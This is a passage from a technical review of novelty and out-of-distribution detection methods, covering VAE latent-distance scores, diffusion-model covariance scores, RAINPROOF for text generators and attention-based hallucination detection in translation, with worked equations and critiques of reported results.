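This argument covers only training inputs, because the loss does not control where the encoder puts novel ones. Vasilev and colleagues expect it to put many of them away from the codes of normal data, and say their detectors work partly because the trained VAE "simply happens" to put abnormal data in slightly different places.

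### Comparing two codes

Their main neighbour score is $S_{\text{dist}}$ with the Bhattacharyya distance between the encoder's Gaussians as the divergence. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance has a closed form:

$$D_B=\frac14\,\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}+\frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

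The first term measures how far apart the means are relative to the spreads. The second is zero when the spreads are equal and grows as they diverge. If the code has several independent dimensions, as in most VAEs, the total distance is the sum of the distances along each dimension.

Suppose the encoder gives the test sample a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Reference sample A has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and reference sample B has 1.3 and 0.4. The distances are

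$$D_B(\text{test},A)=\frac14\cdot\frac{0.04}{0.17}+\frac12\ln\frac{0.17}{0.08}\approx0.059+0.377=0.436$$

$$D_B(\text{test},B)=\frac14\cdot\frac{0.09}{0.32}+\frac12\ln\frac{0.32}{0.32}\approx0.070+0=0.070$$

The nearest reference is B, and the score is 0.070.

A simpler variant ignores the spreads and takes the smallest squared distance between the means. In this example, it picks A (0.04) over B (0.09). If every Gaussian had the same standard deviation σ in every dimension, the Bhattacharyya distance would equal the squared distance between the means divided by 8σ², so both variants would choose the same neighbour and have the same AUROC.

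Another variant passes the mean code of each sample through the decoder, then takes the smallest Bhattacharyya distance between the test sample's resulting distribution over inputs and those of the training samples. This discards the spread of the code, but it avoids counting differences between codes that don't affect the decoder's output. One can also compare only the means of these distributions, which are the reconstructions.

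The reference-free alternative is the penalty from the training loss, KL(q(z|x)‖N(0,I)). In one dimension it is

$$\frac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big)$$

which gives 1.00 for the test sample, 2.13 for A and 1.34 for B. By this score, the test sample is less novel than either of the two training samples. The score rises as the mean moves away from zero, but also as the spread shrinks, and the encoder may give a perfectly normal input a narrow Gaussian simply because it can encode that input precisely.

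Later detectors kept this score. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a version that measures the divergence of each code dimension separately. The score assumes that the codes of normal data follow the standard normal distribution. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) therefore replaces the VAE with a Wasserstein autoencoder, whose training encourages the codes of the training set as a whole to match the chosen distribution. On test images with rain, this widened the gap between the average scores of normal and novel samples.

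### Multiple sclerosis lesions

Vasilev and colleagues first tried their scores on diffusion MRI, which uses the movement of water molecules to reveal the fine structure of tissue. Each voxel has 40 measurements taken along different directions of diffusion and six without diffusion weighting. The VAE treats each voxel as a separate sample, without information about the surrounding tissue. They trained it on scans of 20 healthy volunteers, validated it on scans of six more, and tested it on scans of three patients with multiple sclerosis, which contained over 5 million voxels in all. Human raters had marked the lesions using an additional type of scan.

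The baseline was an earlier detector that uses no neural network. Its score is the Euclidean distance between a voxel's 46 measurements and those of the nearest healthy voxel. The table gives the AUROC for each patient and the average of the three.

| Score | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, raw measurements (baseline) | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
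| Nearest neighbour, full code distributions | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.893 | 0.872 |
| Nearest neighbour, code means only | 0.893 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.871 |
| Nearest neighbour, both voxels reconstructed | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.891 | 0.872 |
| Nearest neighbour, only the test voxel reconstructed | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.897 | 0.881 |
| Nearest neighbour, only the reference voxels reconstructed | 0.830 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
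| KL from N(0,I), no references | 0.803 | 0.773 | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| Training loss, no references | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.879 |

Comparing full code distributions beat the baseline by 0.029 and 0.009 on two patients and lost to it by 0.003 on the third. An average gain of 0.012 over three patients is weak evidence, and the millions of voxels add little to it because voxels from one patient share a scan and a disease history. A fourth patient could easily change the order of the top rows.

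The last row is a likelihood-based score. The training loss of an input is at least the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a high loss suggests an improbable input. The table's version evaluates the loss at several sampled codes. This score needs no stored samples, yet it did better than the comparison of code distributions on the first two patients and worse only on the third. A hybrid that reconstructs the test voxel and measures its distance to the raw healthy voxels had the best average. Reconstruction may remove some measurement noise that would inflate the distance, but the experiment doesn't establish why the hybrid did well.

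All the VAE results are probably somewhat inflated. For each score, Vasilev and colleagues varied the size of the code and the depth and width of the network, and kept the model with the highest AUROC. Computing an AUROC requires marked lesions, and the only ones they describe are those of the three test patients, so they probably chose the models using the test data. The baseline has no architecture to choose, so this search could account for part of the 0.012 lead, perhaps all of it.

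### One digit held out

The other experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In each of ten runs, a different digit was treated as novel and the other nine as normal. The VAE trained on 80% of the normal images, and the test set contained the remaining 20% and all images of the novel digit.

With full code distributions, the AUROC was above 0.80 for eight of the ten digits and highest for the 2, at 0.966. It was 0.641 for the 9 and 0.480 for the 1, slightly worse than guessing. An and Cho's 2015 VAE detector, which scores an image by how probable it is given its reconstructions, did better only on the 5 and the 8.

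Averaged over the ten digits, the scores compare as follows:

| Score | Average AUROC | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, full code distributions | 0.810 | 0.480 |
| Nearest neighbour, code means only | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| Nearest neighbour, full decoder distributions | 0.777 | 0.501 |
| Nearest neighbour, reconstructions only | 0.780 | 0.472 |
| An and Cho's detector | 0.731 | 0.136 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.659 | 0.332 |
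| KL from N(0,I) | 0.457 | 0.146 |

Comparing full distributions and comparing means alone both average about 0.81. The two methods also match on the decoder's side, at about 0.78, and among the patients, at about 0.87. Comparing distributions therefore gave no measurable improvement over comparing points in these experiments. This may be because the encoder gives most inputs similar spreads, in which case the Bhattacharyya distance nearly reduces to the squared distance between the means. Vasilev and colleagues do not report the spreads, so this is a guess. In practice, comparing points is the better choice because it stores half as many numbers per reference sample.

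The neighbour scores' advantage over the reference-free scores on MNIST must therefore come from comparing the test image with stored examples. The VAE's own contribution is harder to determine, because the published digit results don't include a nearest-neighbour distance on raw pixels. Only the brain-scan results include that baseline, and there the VAE's codes were barely better than raw pixels.

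Vasilev and colleagues adopt An and Cho's explanation for the failure on the 1. More complex digits contain strokes that look like a 1, so the VAE learns to represent a 1 without having seen any. They conclude that all their methods can fail when the model has learned the novel features, even partially, from normal data. The reference-free scores fit this account. Their AUROCs for the 1 are far below 0.5, so most 1s score as more normal than the digits on which the VAE trained. Comparing codes with stored neighbours removes most of that inversion but only brings the result up to chance. The explanation does not account for KL doing equally badly on the 5, with an AUROC of 0.144, since a 5 is hardly a single stroke. The comparison of code distributions reached 0.855 on the same digit.

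### Comparing a sample with its neighbours' reconstructions

Any detector based on reconstruction error fails when its autoencoder reconstructs novel inputs well. Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours*, cite earlier research in which a network trained only on 8s also learned to represent 1s, 3s, 6s and 7s. To avoid this problem, they ignore the test image's own reconstruction and use those of its neighbours.

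The method works with ordinary autoencoders, whose encoder f outputs a single code instead of a distribution, as well as with VAEs. It encodes the test image x, finds the K training codes $z_1,\dots,z_K$ closest to f(x) and passes them through the decoder g. With M pixels per image, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1M\|x-g(z_k)\|_1+\frac{1-\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|f(x)-z_k\|$$

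The first term is the average pixel difference between the test image and its neighbours' reconstructions, the second is the average distance between the codes, and α, between 0 and 1, sets their weights. Suppose the network was trained on every digit except 2. It may still reproduce a 2 almost perfectly, but the neighbouring codes belong to other digits. The decoder turns them into images of those digits, so the pixel difference is large.

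Up to a constant and a scale factor, the absolute pixel difference is the negative logarithm of the probability of x under a Laplace distribution (similar to a Gaussian, but with a sharper peak) centred on the neighbour's reconstruction. The first term therefore measures how improbable the test image would be as an output generated from its neighbour's code. This is close to a comparison of two distributions, though not strictly one.

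Mesarcik and colleagues added the method to five kinds of autoencoder. When one class was novel and the rest were normal, the AUROC rose by 10% to 18% on handwritten digits, by 10% to 12% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and by 1% to 7% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten classes). The VAE's gains on these datasets were 12%, 10% and 1%, respectively. When one class was normal and the rest were novel, the gains across all five autoencoders were between 3% and 9%. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

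A breakdown for one architecture, which has a second encoder that turns reconstructions back into codes, gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from:

| Score | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image against its own reconstruction | 0.778 | 0.669 | 0.511 |
| Test image against its neighbours' reconstructions | 0.822 | 0.702 | 0.513 |
| Code of the test image against its neighbours' re-encoded reconstructions | 0.913 | 0.719 | 0.551 |
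| The same, plus the distance to the neighbours' codes | 0.921 | 0.738 | 0.553 |

Switching to the neighbours' reconstructions helped, but on digits and photographs, comparing codes instead of pixels helped more. The breakdown lacks the most useful control, the distance to the neighbours' codes alone, so it does not show whether decoding the neighbours was necessary on these datasets. There is some evidence that decoding the neighbours helps on a dataset of industrial products with defects, where the detector worked best with α above 0.6, which puts most of the weight on the reconstructions.

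The method hardly works on photographs. Its best AUROC on CIFAR-10 with one novel class was 0.560, while plain distance between features from a large pretrained network reached 0.714. Mesarcik and colleagues attribute this to the variety within each class. For example, one aeroplane picture shows the cockpit of a grounded Boeing 747 and another shows a fighter jet in flight, so two normal images can differ more in their pixels than a normal image and a novel one. The method did better than the pretrained features on the digits, with 0.921 against 0.791, and slightly better on the clothing, with 0.763 against 0.746. It did not improve the location of defects in textures such as carpet and tile, though it did well on objects such as bottles and zips. Searching a small code also takes less time than searching the pretrained features.

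These results share a weakness with those on brain scans. The architecture, code size, K and α vary by dataset, and Mesarcik and colleagues call their selections optimal for the reported AUROC without describing separate novel data for choosing them. Comparing numbers across papers is also unreliable. For An and Cho's detector with one digit held out, Vasilev and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.731, while Mesarcik and colleagues report 0.515. This gap between two implementations of the same baseline is larger than most of the differences between methods.

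### What a diffusion model offers without neighbours

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the model receives a noisy image $x_t=x+\sigma_t\varepsilon$, where x is the original image, ε is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the noise's strength. The model learns to predict x from $x_t$. Many original images could have produced the same noisy one. The conditional distribution p(x|x_t) describes how likely each of them is, and an ideal denoiser D outputs the mean of this distribution.

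Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the covariance of this distribution as a sign of novelty. If the training data leave little doubt about what lies under the noise, the plausible originals resemble one another and the covariance is small. The model never outputs the covariance, but an identity due to Miyasawa recovers it from the rate at which the denoiser's output changes with its input:

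$$\mathrm{Cov}(x|x_t)=\sigma_t^2\,\frac{\partial D(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The detector adds noise to the test image, shifts the noisy image slightly in opposite directions and compares the model's two outputs. Repeating this with updated directions gives the largest eigenvalues of the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. These eigenvalues are the variances along the directions in which those clean images differ most. At each noise level, the detector adds up the top few eigenvalues, averages the total over several draws of noise, subtracts the mean for training images and divides by their standard deviation. It then sums the results over the noise levels. It stores only a mean and a standard deviation per noise level from the training set.

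The theoretical case for larger covariances on novel images has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues start from the fact that a denoiser trained on normal data makes larger errors on novel images than a denoiser trained on those novel images would. They infer that its errors are larger on novel images than on normal ones, which doesn't follow. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, express the average error on novel images minus the average error on normal ones as the sum of two parts. The first part comes from the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The second depends on which images are inherently easier to denoise, and it is negative if the novel images are easier. When the normal images were photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and the novel ones were street-view house numbers, the first part offset only 18%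 to 51% of the second, so the denoiser made smaller errors on the novel images.

The covariance can still help in such a case. Javid and colleagues prove this for normal data that lie on two parallel sheets and novel data halfway between them. A one-dimensional version of their example needs only a few numbers. Let normal samples be −1 or +1 with equal probability, let the novel sample be 0, and let the noise have standard deviation 1. Given a noisy value y, the ideal denoiser predicts tanh(y), and the variance of the plausible originals is 1 − tanh²(y). Averaged over the noise:

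| Sample | Mean squared denoising error | Mean variance of the plausible originals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (−1 or +1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Novel (0) | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The novel sample has the smaller error because the denoiser averages −1 and +1 and so predicts values near 0, close to the novel sample. Its variance is larger because its noisy versions could have come from either normal value. With less noise, the denoiser can distinguish the two values, and the novel sample again has the larger error.

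The covariance cannot help detect novelty if the normal data follow a single Gaussian, because it is then the same for every noisy input. It also becomes useless under heavy noise, where normal and novel inputs end up with the same covariance, though the two papers give different reasons. Shoushtari and colleagues state that all the eigenvalues approach the noise variance. Javid and colleagues prove, for mixtures of Gaussians, that the covariance approaches that of the training data. This makes more sense, because once noise has obscured the image, the model's estimate can depend only on what training images are like in general.

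Shoushtari and colleagues tested EigenScore on 12 pairs of normal and novel datasets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house numbers and a collection of celebrity faces. Its average AUROC was 0.869, against 0.817 for the best competitor, a detector based on reconstruction by a diffusion model. The advantage was largest where the datasets were most alike. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as novel, EigenScore reached 0.884 and that competitor 0.618. The competitor did better in all three comparisons where the house numbers were novel, scoring 0.870 to EigenScore's 0.683 with CIFAR-100 as normal. Most of the useful information is in the largest eigenvalue, which alone gave an average AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.834 for the top three under the same settings. Mean squared denoising error, used as the novelty score, had an average AUROC of only 0.652.

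DUO combines denoising error with a related measure of sensitivity. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how the activations at an intermediate layer of the denoiser respond. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of these responses. Miyasawa's identity applies only to the denoiser's final output, so this score does not exactly measure the spread of p(x|x_t). Javid and colleagues argue for using an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel informative responses. In the cases they examined, the best intermediate layers separated novel from normal images better than the output did.

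DUO needs no novel data to choose its settings. It rotates and flips normal images, then chooses the layer at which the sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. It picks the noise levels at which the scores of unaltered normal images vary least relative to their mean. It also uses normal images to set the weights of the two signals.

On the same 12 pairs, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.897 and EigenScore 0.838. Most of the improvement came from the pairs with house numbers as the novel data, where EigenScore had been weak. With CIFAR-10 as normal, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.810 to 0.986. The two methods scored about the same on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 0.876 and 0.880. DUO was still close to chance, at 0.544, with CIFAR-100 as normal and faces as novel. It took 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, and EigenScore took 9.48 seconds.

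EigenScore's figure of 0.838 is lower than the 0.869 in its own paper, although Shoushtari is an author of both papers. The choice of settings may explain the difference. The main result in the original paper used a number of noise levels and an averaging method tuned on validation data, while additional experiments with fixed settings gave averages of 0.832 to 0.840 for five noise levels. The score changed most for CIFAR-100 against faces, from 0.700 in the main result to 0.448 with fixed settings and 0.427 in the DUO paper. If 0.838 is the fairer figure, EigenScore's lead over the reconstruction-based competitor shrinks from 0.052 to 0.021.

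Neither paper includes a neighbour-based detector in its main comparison, so their results do not show whether a neighbour search would improve on these scores. It might, because the spread of p(x|x_t), like entropy, can be high for a normal image that is hard to denoise. Comparing the covariance of this distribution with those for the most similar training images could show that such uncertainty is ordinary for images of that kind.

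## How does it work for text generators and machine translation?

A text generator computes a distribution for every token it writes, so a detector needs no extra model to obtain these distributions. RAINPROOF (2022) compares next-word distributions to recognise novel inputs, such as a Catalan sentence given to a Spanish translation system. Wass-to-Data (2022) compares attention distributions, which describe how a translation model weights the words of the source sentence. It aims to recognise hallucinations, which are translations whose content the source does not support. Both methods date from an earlier generation of models. For example, the German–English model behind the main hallucination results has only about 77 million parameters.

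### Scoring with and without reference sentences

Darrin and colleagues designed RAINPROOF for models whose interface returns output probabilities but no internal states. One version averages the next-token distributions of each sentence and finds the reference sentence with the most similar average.

RAINPROOF calls this search an information projection. Projecting a distribution onto a set means finding the member of the set with the smallest divergence from it. The classical results mostly concern convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. RAINPROOF's set contains only the stored sentences, so its projection is a nearest-neighbour search. Including mixtures would make the detector more lenient, because a test sentence could then match a mixture of references without resembling any one of them.

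Averaging keeps the reference set small, but it loses both the order of the words and how certain the model was at each step. For example, with a vocabulary of two words, a model that is certain of the first word at one step and of the second word at the next produces the distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). A sentence for which the model gives both words equal probability at every step has the same average.

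The reference-free version avoids this loss by scoring each step before averaging:

$$S_{\text{free}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(x)|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal S(x)}D_\alpha(p\,\|\,u)$$

Here u gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Each term equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the Rényi entropy of p, so the score is highest when the model is certain of every token. Darrin and colleagues nevertheless describe the score as a measure of the model's uncertainty and expect it to be high for novel inputs. In their results, high scores are correlated with poor translations, even among normal sentences. This suggests that they reversed the sign in their experiments, since models are usually less certain when they translate badly.

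Darrin and colleagues also tried this score on the averaged distributions, but it could not separate novel from normal sentences. They suspect that averaging destroys the information about uncertainty at each step.

### Why improbable words matter

The order α of the Rényi divergence determines how much improbable words count. For example, the vocabulary of an assistant for hotel and restaurant bookings consists of common words, booking terms and words from other subjects. Suppose the average probabilities of these three groups are (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) for a reference sentence. One test sentence has (0.80, 0.1999, 0.0001), which doubles the share of booking terms. Another has (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), which raises the share of words from other subjects 200-fold, but only to 2%.

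| Measure | More booking terms | More words from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| KL, reference first | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Rényi, order 0.1 | 0.0044 | 0.0072 |

All the values shrink as α falls, but the ranking depends only on which values are larger. The first two measures rank the sentence with more booking terms as more novel, while the measure of order 0.1 ranks the other sentence as more novel.

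The reason follows from the definition of the divergence, which implies

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,D_{1-\alpha}(Q\|P)$$

As α approaches 0, the ranking therefore approaches that of KL divergence with the test distribution as its first argument. That divergence is large when the test distribution gives noticeable probability to words that have almost no probability under the reference. Darrin and colleagues describe order 0 as counting the words that have nonzero probability in both distributions. Because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, every sentence would score 0 at that order, so useful orders are small but positive.

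In the dialogue experiments, low orders worked best. When the novel inputs were everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, the comparison with references reached an AUROC of 0.91 with the Rényi divergence, 0.75 with the Fisher–Rao distance (which ranks neighbours the same way as the Rényi divergence of order 1/2) and 0.61 with KL. On multi-speaker conversations from the MELD dataset, the corresponding figures were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.67.

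Darrin and colleagues infer that the distribution's tail, its many improbable words, carries information about the context. This is plausible because words like "the" dominate the average for almost any English sentence, and the sentence's topic shows mainly in small changes to the probabilities of rarer words. But they tested different values of α on the same kinds of novel dialogue that they report results for, and describe no separate data for choosing it, so the advantage of the Rényi divergence may be somewhat inflated.

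### Unfamiliar languages, subjects and conversations

Darrin and colleagues tested three kinds of novelty. For language shifts, they gave translation models sentences in a language other than the one they had learned to translate. For domain shifts, the language stayed the same but the subject changed, from everyday sentences or news to medical texts or parliamentary debates. For dialogue shifts, they took a chatbot trained on task-oriented conversations and gave it other kinds of dialogue, such as telephone calls and meetings. Most test sets contained up to 3,000 samples.

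They also tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model that follows written instructions, by asking it to translate sentences into English. They treated German as novel because BLOOMZ's developers had not specifically trained it on German.

The main baseline is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the encoder's features for a sentence are from the mean features of the reference set, relative to how much the features vary in each direction. Unlike RAINPROOF, it needs access to the model's internal states. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the FPR, which here is the share of normal samples flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones.

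| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue | BLOOMZ, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest reference, Rényi | 0.88 (34%) | 0.86 (50%) | 0.86 (52%) | 0.71 (80%) |
| Nearest reference, Fisher–Rao | 0.88 (35%) | 0.81 (69%) | 0.76 (75%) | 0.70 (82%) |
| Reference-free, Rényi | 0.95 (25%) | 0.85 (62%) | 0.79 (64%) | 0.58 (92%) |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.87 (44%) | 0.79 (77%) | 0.66 (72%) | 0.59 (90%) |
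| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 (26%) | 0.78 (59%) | 0.84 (55%) | 0.66 (89%) |

References helped with dialogue and BLOOMZ, made little difference to the AUROC for domain shifts (though they lowered the FPR), and did harm for language shifts. The individual language pairs show where the harm arose:

| Model's language | Novel language | Reference-free | Nearest reference | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
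| German | Dutch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| German | French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Spanish | French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Spanish | Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | Catalan | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Dutch | Afrikaans | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Both versions of RAINPROOF separate the first three pairs perfectly. The two tests with French were particularly easy because the French sentences came from news and the normal ones from a collection of everyday sentences. The whole difference comes from Portuguese, Catalan and Afrikaans, probably because a closely related language makes the model uncertain at some words but not at others, and averaging loses this pattern. A new subject or kind of conversation changes which words are probable, and the average preserves that.

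The paper's results for the Mahalanobis distance are inconsistent. Its six AUROCs average 0.81, but the paper's summary gives 0.92. The averages for both RAINPROOF versions match the summary. If 0.81 is right, the comparison with references beat the Mahalanobis distance on language shifts instead of losing to it. Darrin and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance is poorly suited to text generation because it assumes that normal features form a single cluster, and their plots of encoder features show several.

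The AUROC gain on BLOOMZ, from 0.58 to 0.71, is the largest, but the detector is still not usable, because catching 95% of the German sentences would mean flagging 80% of the sentences in familiar languages. On another large translation model, which Facebook entered in a competition, references improved the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.74 and raised the FPR from 80% to 87%.

### Novel sentences that the model translates well

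An operator may care more about whether a translation is good than whether the original sentence is novel. Darrin and colleagues therefore removed the sentences that each detector flagged and measured the quality of the remaining translations with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one. Their threshold removed about 20% of normal sentences.

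Across all the translation tests, the mean BLEU without a detector was 48.1. Filtering with references raised it by 2.8 points, and the reference-free version raised it by 6.7. A simple filter based on the probability of the whole translation raised it most, by 7.2 points, although it removed only 44% of the novel sentences, compared with 60% for the filter with references. The simple filter had an advantage because Darrin and colleagues gave its translation model additional training on development data. The filter with references also removed 19% of the normal sentences, but the mean BLEU of the remaining ones rose by only 0.2 because it discarded good and bad translations almost equally.

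For language shifts, filtering with references still improved the novel translations that it kept, from a mean BLEU of 18.3 to 24.7. For domain shifts it made the mean worse, from 43.3 to 37.4. The four domain tests explain why:

| Novel text | Sentences removed | Mean BLEU before | Mean BLEU of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish medical | 95% | 59.4 | 44.5 |
| German medical | 62% | 52.2 | 43.6 |
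| Spanish parliamentary | 89% | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| German parliamentary | 6% | 28.4 | 27.4 |

The models translated the medical texts well. Spanish medical sentences had a mean BLEU of 59.4, almost the same as the 59.6 for normal Spanish sentences, and German medical sentences scored far above normal German news, at 52.2 against 34.1. The detector correctly flagged the medical sentences as novel, but removing them left a smaller set with worse translations. It also kept nearly all the German parliamentary sentences, which had the worst translations.

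Darrin and colleagues conclude that RAINPROOF's scores agree with translation quality better than those of other detectors. This holds for the version without references, but much less for the version with them. On domain shifts, the scores from the version with references had zero correlation with BLEU for normal sentences and a correlation of +0.19 for novel ones, so novel sentences with higher novelty scores tended to be translated slightly better. This version may still be the right choice for a service that must refuse certain subjects, but it is a poor guide to which translations to trust.

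Raising the threshold until 99% of normal sentences pass does not solve this. The detector with references then removes 27% of the novel sentences in the domain tests, but the mean BLEU of the remaining sentences still falls by 3.1 points. It also removes only 11% of the sentences in unfamiliar languages, compared with 35% for the reference-free version.

### The nearest sentence as an explanation

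Unlike a reference-free score, a comparison with references can show an operator the sentence on which the score depends. In one of Darrin and colleagues' examples, a Spanish–English model received the Catalan sentence "Ahir a la nit vàrem treballar fins a les deu" ("Last night we worked until ten") and copied it instead of translating it. The nearest reference was the Spanish idiom "Dar gato por liebre", roughly "to pass off a cat as a hare", which has nothing to do with the Catalan sentence. The score was 1.23.

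For "Austràlia no és Àustria", the output was the nearly correct "Austràlia is not Austria", and the nearest reference was "La vida no es fácil" ("Life is not easy"). The score was 0.82. The two sentences share a grammatical structure but little meaning.

Darrin and colleagues conclude that the model handles a sentence better when its nearest reference is close to it in score and meaning, and that an operator can use this to check the detector's decision. A handful of examples is weak support for this, and one of them is evidence against it. The model translated the sentence with the lowest score, 0.74, as "This is a molt estranya card" instead of "This is a very strange letter". The nearest reference also doesn't show which words made the distributions differ. A list of the words that contribute most to the divergence would be more informative, and a detector could compute it from the same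 probabilities.

### Attention in a hallucinated translation

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) looks for faulty outputs instead of novel inputs. Its detectors flag translations whose attention differs from what is usual in a reference set of good translations.

For every token it writes, a translation model with cross-attention distributes weights that sum to one over the source tokens. The detectors take these weights from the last layer of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, and average them over the layer's parallel attention units and over all output tokens. The result is a single distribution π over positions in the source sentence. In a good translation, most source words receive some weight, but in a hallucination, most of the weight often falls on a few irrelevant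 tokens, such as punctuation or the end-of-sentence marker.

The simplest detector, Wass-to-Unif, needs no references. Its score is the total variation distance between π and a distribution that weights all source tokens equally. The score depends on how concentrated the attention is, but not on where. For a source of five tokens, the attention distributions (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.90) and (0.02, 0.02, 0.90, 0.02, 0.04) both score 0.70.

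Wass-to-Data compares π with the attention distributions of good translations and uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, with the cost of moving weight equal to the number of positions it moves. For positions on a line, this distance is the sum of the differences between the cumulative weights:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sum_j\Big|\sum_{i\le j}P_i-\sum_{i\le j}Q_i\Big|$$

The two examples now have different distances from equal weights, 1.78 for attention concentrated on the last token and 1.04 for attention concentrated on the middle token.

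The procedure has four steps:

1. Offline, the translation model processes held-out sentences, and the detector stores the attention distributions for the best translations. Guerreiro and colleagues kept 250,000, chosen by an automatic quality metric.
2. For a test translation of m tokens, the detector keeps only references whose translations have between 0.9m and 1.1m tokens, and draws up to 1,000 of them at random.
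3. It computes the Wasserstein-1 distance from the test translation's π to each of these references.
4. It averages the four smallest distances to obtain the score.

A third detector, Wass-Combo, first applies Wass-to-Unif. If the score exceeds that of 99.9% of held-out translations, Wass-Combo rescales it to match the range of Wass-to-Data scores and skips the neighbour search, since these are the most obvious cases. Otherwise it uses the Wass-to-Data score.

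### Why the references need a similar length

The length filter in step 2 prevents differences in length from being mistaken for differences in attention. Equal attention over five source tokens and equal attention over ten are both ordinary, but the distance between them is 2.5, more than the 1.78 in the five-token example where 90% of the attention falls on the last token. Without the filter, a short reference set or an unlucky draw could leave a normal translation with no suitable neighbour.

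The filter makes the detector condition on context, because it compares a translation's attention with what is normal for good translations of about the same length rather than for good translations in general. The procedure therefore combines the two ways of choosing a neighbour, using a simple property of the output to select candidates and then the distributions to determine which are nearest.

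The filter uses the length of the translation, which makes repetitions easier to detect. Suppose the model turns a 10-token source into a 20-token translation by repeating a phrase. Good translations of 18 to 22 tokens usually come from sources of around 20 tokens, so their attention covers about twice as many positions. If attention is spread evenly over each source, the distance between the attention distributions for a 10-token and a 20-token source is 5. A filter on source length would compare the faulty translation with translations of other 10-token sources, and this difference would disappear.

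Choosing references at random instead of using the filter reduced the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.807 and raised the FPR from 48% to 57%. In this study, the FPR is the share of translations without hallucinations that are flagged when the detector catches 90% of hallucinations. Widening the window from 10% to 20% on either side made little difference, but widening it to 50% reduced the AUROC to 0.828.

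The distance the attention weight moves also mattered. The AUROC was 0.818 with a cost function that ignores this distance, so the location of the attention is informative.

The quality of the references mattered less. An unfiltered set gave an AUROC of 0.833, only 0.009 below the result with the best translations. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that the model's attention when it hallucinates differs from its attention for most other translations, including those that are incorrect but not hallucinated. Hallucinations are also rare, so an unfiltered set contains few that could serve as neighbours.

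The best number of neighbours depends on the measure used. With 1 to 32 neighbours, the AUROC stayed between 0.832 and 0.843 and was highest with two. The FPR fell from 52% with one neighbour to 47% with 32. Guerreiro and colleagues advise against using only one neighbour because the result can be unstable.

### Which hallucinations each detector catches

The main test used 3,415 German–English translations that people had checked for hallucinations. Of these, 118 were fully detached from the source. For example, an invitation to open the windows and enjoy the view was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were strongly detached, meaning they kept some connection to the source, and 86 were oscillatory, meaning they repeated words or phrases. The remaining 3,121 included 1,073 translations with other errors.

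The table gives the AUROC, with the FPR in brackets. Two of the detectors don't use past translations as references. One uses the average log-probability of the translation's tokens. The other uses LaBSE, a separate model trained on more than 20 billion sentences, to measure how similar the source and the translation are in meaning.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
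|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.804 (72%) | 0.964 (3%) | 0.722 (88%) | 0.698 (79%) |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.842 (48%) | 0.882 (37%) | 0.776 (64%) | 0.878 (40%) |
| Wass-Combo | 0.872 (48%) | 0.966 (4%) | 0.789 (65%) | 0.857 (41%) |
| Token log-probability | 0.834 (59%) | 0.956 (5%) | 0.802 (65%) | 0.711 (73%) |
| LaBSE | 0.917 (27%) | 0.989 (1%) | 0.897 (29%) | 0.846 (50%) |

Comparing attention with references instead of equal weights lowered the overall FPR by 24 percentage points, according to the paper's table (its text gives 30). Most of this improvement comes from oscillatory hallucinations, whose attention may be spread too widely for Wass-to-Unif to distinguish it from normal attention.

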